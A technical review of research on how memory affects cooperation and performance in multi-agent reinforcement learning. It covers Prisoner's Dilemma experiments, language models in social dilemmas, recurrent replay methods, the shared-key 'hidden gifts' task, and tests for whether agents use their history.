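Even a memory of the entire game may not lead to cooperation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, A2C agents with recurrent networks played a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma and ended up defecting when they trained only with each other. Mutual cooperation gave each agent 1 point and mutual defection gave 0, while a lone defector got 2 and a lone cooperator got −1.

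Impatience can't explain the defection, because the discount factor was 0.99 and grim trigger can sustain cooperation at 0.5 with these payoffs. But when agents played half their games against fixed strategies, they learned to cooperate with each other. Each fixed strategy had five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, so the opponents varied widely. The learning agents didn't know which kind of opponent they faced and had to infer it from its moves. The results were similar across ten random seeds and for a second algorithm, which learns to predict the course of a game and simulates 15 rounds ahead before choosing a move.

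The paper explains this result in three steps, and tests each separately.

1. An agent that trains only against varied fixed strategies learns to recognise its opponent's strategy during a game and adapt to it. Its network weights stay the same during the game, and only its internal summary of past moves changes.
2. Another agent can exploit this adaptability through extortion. It rewards its partner just enough to make cooperation worthwhile but keeps the larger share. When the researchers froze an adaptive A2C agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent earned about 1.25 points per round, more than the 1 point it would have got from mutual cooperation.
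3. When two extorting agents train together, each gives the other a reason to cooperate. They become more cooperative within each game, and training then reinforces this behaviour.

In mixed training, an agent plays against both fixed strategies and other learners. Playing against fixed strategies keeps it adaptable, so other learners can extort it, and its own training also rewards it for extorting them.

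A second ablation supports the idea that cooperation depends on agents having to infer whom they are facing. The researchers kept the mixture of opponents but told each agent either that its opponent was another learner or, if it faced a fixed strategy, that strategy's probabilities. The learners then defected against each other, even though they had met the same varied opponents and could remember the whole game. Memory and varied opponents were therefore not enough to produce cooperation. Once agents knew they were facing another learner, they no longer had to adapt during the game and could learn to defect.

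This ablation doesn't prove that extortion produces cooperation. Agents that can't identify their opponents may carry over useful habits, such as rewarding cooperation, from games against fixed strategies to games against other learners. Telling them who they are facing would remove that effect too. However, snapshots from partway through training support the extortion account, since the agents seemed to attempt extortion early in a game and cooperate more later.

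The third step is the weakest for A2C. Two extorting A2C agents moved towards cooperation at first, but on some seeds they later returned to defection, which the paper attributes to unstable training. The A2C agent in the second step also exploited its opponent irregularly, so it may have found a weakness specific to that network.

The experiment measured cooperation rather than equilibrium. Cooperating throughout can't be an equilibrium when a game always lasts 100 rounds, because either player could earn 2 instead of 1 by defecting in the last round. The paper treats 100 rounds as approximating an endless game because the networks are small.

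Changing partners reduced cooperation in Kasberger and colleagues' groups of ten, but mixed training increased it here, possibly because the opponents were more varied. The ten Q-learners in each group all learned the same way and remembered only one round. The A2C agents met many different strategies and could use a whole game to tell them apart. Zhu and Lin's result on unknown opponents suggests that a long memory is more useful in that situation than against a single known partner.

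### Longer histories can reduce cooperation between language models

Language models often cooperate less when they see a longer history of play. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models in four social dilemmas of up to 500 rounds, showing them between 0 and 80 past rounds. Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95% or more in the other ten. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it saw two past rounds but only 21% when it saw 80. Cooperation largely recovered when the researchers replaced the history with an equally long record of cooperation, so the content of the history mattered. The decline was often smaller when the models didn't write out their reasoning. This finding may not apply to agents trained in the game, because the language models' weights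 stayed fixed as they played, so a model that reacted badly to an old defection couldn't learn from the reward it lost. A2C or DQN agents can learn to ignore old rounds that don't help them, although the Q-learners' results show that they may not without enough exploration. Training can also change how language models use their history. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning, its cooperation rate with 80 rounds of history rose by 15 to 79 percentage points, depending on the game.

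## Memory as a substitute for what an agent cannot see

In a repeated game, players see every move, and memory lets them reward and punish each other. In many other tasks, agents can't see everything that affects their rewards, and memory can supply some of the missing information. The studies described here measured reward or how often a team succeeded, not whether the agents reached an equilibrium.

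### One image, two images and a longer record

An environment is partially observable if an agent's current observation leaves out part of the state that affects what happens next. Suppose a predator receives one image of a grid at each step. An image that shows the prey in column 5 gives its position but not its direction. If the previous image shows it in column 4, the prey is moving right and will probably be in column 6 next. Once the prey leaves the predator's field of view, the predator can estimate its position only if it remembers the last two images of the prey and how long ago it saw them.

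The simplest form of memory is frame stacking, where the network receives the last k observations together. With k = 4, the stack contains both useful images for the first two steps after the prey disappears. At the third step it contains only one, which shows the prey's position but not its direction, and from the fourth step on it contains neither.

A recurrent network instead updates an internal state h at each step, using the previous state and the new observation o:

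hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

A recurrent agent chooses its action from its internal state hₜ. This state has a fixed size, so a longer history doesn't make the network's input larger, and the state could in principle hold the prey's last known position for hundreds of steps. But the network has to learn what to keep, and new information can overwrite old. A stack of the last k observations keeps exact copies, but the network's input grows with k, and anything older than k steps is lost.

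Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, compared stacked screens with recurrence in a version of Pong that blanked each screen with probability 1/2. A player needs at least two visible screens to work out the ball's velocity. A stack of four contains that many 69% of the time, and a stack of ten 99% of the time. They gave one DQN the last ten screens together, and gave a recurrent DQN one screen at a time and trained it on ten-step sequences. The recurrent DQN played well, but they found no systematic advantage for recurrence when both networks had the same length of history.

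Results were also mixed on nine ordinary Atari games, where DQN received four screens. The recurrent network scored 2,875 to DQN's 519 in Frostbite, but 3,269 to DQN's 6,923 in Beam Rider. Its performance held up better than DQN's when the researchers trained both networks on complete screens and then tested them with blanked ones.

### Recurrent DQN and its replay buffer

Recurrence complicates DQN's replay buffer because the network needs a starting internal state to train on a sequence from the middle of an old episode. Hausknecht and Stone tried replaying whole episodes from the beginning, which gives the right starting state but makes the training data highly correlated. They also tried starting at a random point with the internal state set to zero. Both methods worked about equally well in their games, but starting from zero makes it harder for the network to learn to use information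 from before the sequence.

Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues studied two remedies in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*. The stored-state method saves the network's internal state along with the observations, but the saved state matches the current network less and less as the weights change. Burn-in reduces this mismatch by running the current network over some earlier observations, without training on them, to rebuild the internal state.

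Burn-in takes extra computation because its steps serve only to rebuild the internal state. According to Clark, Evers and Hare (2025), in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow*, the original version used 40 burn-in steps for every 80 training steps, or a third of the processing. Each batch of 64 sequences required 15,360 passes through the image-processing layers, which is only 3 per value updated but 240 per independent sequence. *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (2023) used shorter training sequences and a much longer burn-in to limit the mismatch when only one copy of the agent collected data.

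Clark and colleagues reduce the computation needed by processing older observations with a fixed, pretrained image network, so the buffer can store the network's outputs without them going out of date. On five Atari games, their agent scored 22.9% higher than one with an ordinary recurrent layer and took 84% less time to train. But it also had 160 steps of context instead of 20, which may explain part of the higher score.

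Neither stored states nor burn-in fixes outdated data about partners, because an old sequence still records how a partner used to behave, even if the agent's internal state is accurate.

### How far back recurrent A2C and PPO can learn

A2C and PPO train on recent sequences, so their stored internal states are nearly up to date. But PPO makes several updates on each batch, and the states become slightly outdated after the first update. *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) presents a version of PPO that can recompute the states before each pass over the data.

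A bigger limitation is the length of the training sequences. Training adjusts a recurrent network by tracing the effect of its internal state back through a fixed number of steps, a process called unrolling. If the network is unrolled for ten steps, it gets no direct training signal for storing something at step 1 that it will need at step 50. It may still learn to do so if storing the same kind of information also helps within ten steps.

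Rewards can influence earlier actions over longer periods, because returns and the critic's estimates carry them back. What an agent needs to remember and how long it must wait for a reward are therefore separate difficulties. Ni, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, define a length for each:

- A policy's memory length is the smallest number of recent steps that determines its action probabilities.
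- The credit assignment length is the smallest number of future steps over which the best action earns more than every alternative.

An agent that must pick up a key long before it reaches a door may need only a short memory, but it has to learn that picking up the key led to a much later reward. If an agent must recall an early signal but gets immediate feedback on every action, it needs a long memory but does not have to trace rewards back to much earlier actions. Ni and colleagues found that transformers, which look back over a window of past inputs, could use observations from 1,500 steps earlier but did not improve long-term credit assignment. A longer memory may therefore not help an agent work out which of its actions led to a delayed reward.

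### One key for two doors

Malenfant and Richards (2026), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied a task that combines delayed rewards with hidden actions by a partner. They placed two agents on a 4 by 4 grid with a locked door for each agent and one key to share. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earn another 1 if both doors are opened within 150 steps. To earn the shared reward, the first agent to use the key must then drop it for the other. Each agent sees only the nine cells around it, and an agent that finds the key can't tell whether its partner has already used it. Malenfant and Richards call the dropped key a "hidden gift".

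The agents have no conflict of interest. An agent that has opened its door has no further use for the key and earns 1 more if its partner uses it. If both agents know how to open doors but the one with the key keeps it, they aren't at an equilibrium, because that agent would gain by dropping the key.

The researchers tested nine algorithms, all with recurrent policies: independent PPO, MAPPO, a plain actor-critic method, COMA, VDN, QMIX, QTRAN, MAVEN and SAF. Each had ten training runs of 10,000 episodes in 32 parallel environments. All nine ended up opening both doors less often than agents that acted at random, and the results chart only goes up to 6%. VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and MAVEN agents stopped dropping the key altogether. Independent PPO and MAPPO agents did learn to open their own doors.

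Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't help. Malenfant and Richards then added each agent's own last action as an input to four of the algorithms. With this input, the plain actor-critic agents did far better than random, although their success varied a lot (the chart's scale reaches 50%). MAPPO, COMA and QMIX still failed.

The researchers argue that agents need to know they dropped the key to connect this with the later reward. The program draws each action from the probabilities a policy outputs, so a recurrent network has no direct record of the action unless it receives the action as input. But an agent whose door is open and who isn't holding the key must have dropped it, so agents already had this information in the earlier test. Adding the last action as input may have made the connection easier to learn, or it may have helped in some other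 way, such as keeping track of movement.

Malenfant and Richards suggest that PPO's clipping may explain why MAPPO failed where the plain actor-critic method succeeded, but other differences could explain it too. MAPPO trained on ten-step chunks, although the reward could arrive much later than ten steps after a drop. It also relied more on its critic. Under its settings, a reward 30 steps after an action directly contributes only (0.99 × 0.95)³⁰, or about 16%, of its size to the action's estimated advantage, compared with 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, for the actor-critic agents. The settings also list a joint policy network for the actor-critic agents, so these agents don't seem to have been fully independent.

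The two-agent test didn't include independent DQN. In a simpler version with one agent and one door, DQN never settled above 50% success, even after an extensive search for better settings. DQN ran in one environment at a time, while PPO and the actor-critic method ran in 32, so the comparison may overstate DQN's weakness.

Actor-critic agents that received their last two or four actions did worse than agents that received only their last action, while those that received eight or sixteen did about as well. Their success also depended on the same agent always moving first. It fell sharply when the agents took turns going first, and almost disappeared when the first mover was random.

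### High scores from conventions

Agents that train together can also learn a convention, a fixed pattern of behaviour that works only because the whole team follows it. In theory, agents in a partially observable team task should use their history to infer both the hidden state and what their partners will do. This would restore the Markov property, meaning that nothing else from the past would improve predictions of the future. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* that recurrent agents often score highly without making these inferences.

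The researchers designed a Prediction Game for four agents. At each step, an agent sees the previous actions of its two neighbours, chooses its own action and predicts the other agents' actions. All four share a reward for accurate predictions. The researchers trained independent PPO agents with separate networks, with and without recurrence, as well as "blind" agents that received no observations, not even their own past actions. After training, they replaced two of the four agents with partners that followed fixed rules.

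| Partners | Recurrent | No memory | Recurrent, blind | No memory, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 9.97 | 9.59 | 8.94 | 9.23 |
| Two replaced | 4.80 | 4.04 | 4.57 | 4.62 |

Agents that can't see each other's actions can still score well if each one always repeats one action of its own, because the others can learn to predict it. This convention is also a Nash equilibrium, since perfect predictions earn the highest possible reward. A test for exploitability would therefore not detect that the agents do poorly with partners they didn't train with.

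With the new partners, agents that could see did about as badly as blind ones, and memory gave no clear advantage. Some of the drop in performance was unavoidable because the new partners started at a random point in their routines, but agents that inferred their partners' behaviour should still have done better than blind ones.

Tessera and colleagues also found low mutual information between the agents' observations and actions, and between their internal states and actions. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The low values are consistent with a convention, but they are weaker evidence than the change of partners. If every agent always does the same thing, observations hardly vary, so mutual information will be near zero even for an agent that would respond if they changed.

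To see whether the agents could learn to infer, the researchers trained new ones with two fixed-rule partners from the start. Each partner repeated an action for k steps, then moved to the next in a cycle. With k = 3 and four actions, a partner might play 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0. An agent that always predicts a repeat of the last action is right about two-thirds of the time here. Recurrent agents learned to predict their partners well, while agents without memory did worse and blind agents failed. Mutual information was also much higher than before. The same kind of network can therefore learn to use its observations and memory when a convention isn't enough.

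The task may require less inference than the researchers intended, though. In their formula, the random start changes a partner's first action but not the steps at which it switches. With k = 3, it always switches after 3, 6 and 9 steps. If k stays the same throughout training, an agent can predict every move after the first from the partner's last action and the number of steps since the episode began. Memory might then help only by letting the agent keep track of the step number. Giving the step number to agents without memory would test this.

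The study found that established benchmarks differ in how much memory they require. Recurrent agents did much better than agents without memory in StarCraft-like battles with random starting positions. In Hanabi, agents without memory did almost as well as recurrent ones, probably because their observations included the entire discard pile. Agents without memory did better than recurrent agents at controlling the separate parts of a simulated robot, where even blind agents sometimes made progress.

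A network's internal state reflects the current observation as well as the past, so an action can depend on that state without depending on the past. In their 2026 study of 37 scenarios, Tessera and colleagues therefore measured how much the internal state helps predict the action once the current observation is known. All the trained policies depended on history to some extent, even in scenarios where memory didn't improve returns. The size of this dependence is a poor predictor of how much memory improves returns. In Simple Reference, history explained only about 6% of the uncertainty about actions that remained after accounting for the current observation, yet recurrence clearly improved the score.

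### Testing whether longer memory helps

A longer memory should help if the past contains information that the current observation lacks and that would change the best action. Ni and colleagues prove that if the last m steps predict the next observation and the expected reward as well as the full history does, then some optimal policy needs only those m steps. For example, slow predators that can see everyone's position and velocity may need no memory. Like Zhu and Lin's result for repeated games, this result applies only when partners' policies are fixed.

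Beyond that limit, a longer memory only gives the agent more inputs it must learn to ignore. This could explain why remembering two or four past actions worked less well than remembering one in the shared-key task, but not why remembering eight or sixteen worked well again.

Researchers can estimate how much memory could help an agent by giving it the missing information directly. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) do this with the game Battleship in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*. A basic agent sees only whether its last shot hit, a second sees a record of all its hits and misses, and a third also sees where the ships are. The difference in performance between the first two shows how much a perfect memory would add. The third agent's performance is an upper limit that memory alone usually can't reach. If extra information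 makes no difference, either the agent doesn't need it or something else is limiting its performance.

Recurrent agents may also do better for reasons unrelated to memory. Tao and colleagues found that, in some simulated robot tasks, recurrent agents with incomplete observations beat memoryless agents that saw the full state. Wider networks and more parallel copies of the environment also improved results, so a fair comparison should match these settings. A good control is a recurrent network of the same size and structure whose internal state resets at every step, in both training and testing, so that it has no access to the past.

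Shuffling an agent's history can show whether the order of events matters. When Malenfant and Richards trained actor-critic agents on their last eight actions in random order, success fell almost to zero. But shuffling also hid which action was the most recent, and that action alone was enough for agents to succeed. Keeping the most recent action in place and shuffling only the other seven would show whether the order of the older actions matters. Researchers can also shuffle the history of an agent that has already been trained, but the agent may then fail just because the input differs from what it saw in training.

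Testing an agent with unfamiliar partners helps researchers tell whether it infers what its partner is like or relies on a convention, especially if the partners vary and the agent has to work out which kind it is facing. Researchers should compare agents with and without memory, and measure reward at each stage of an episode as well as in total. An agent that uses its memory to learn about its partner should make better predictions as the episode goes on, while an agent that relies on a convention should do no better at the end than at the start.
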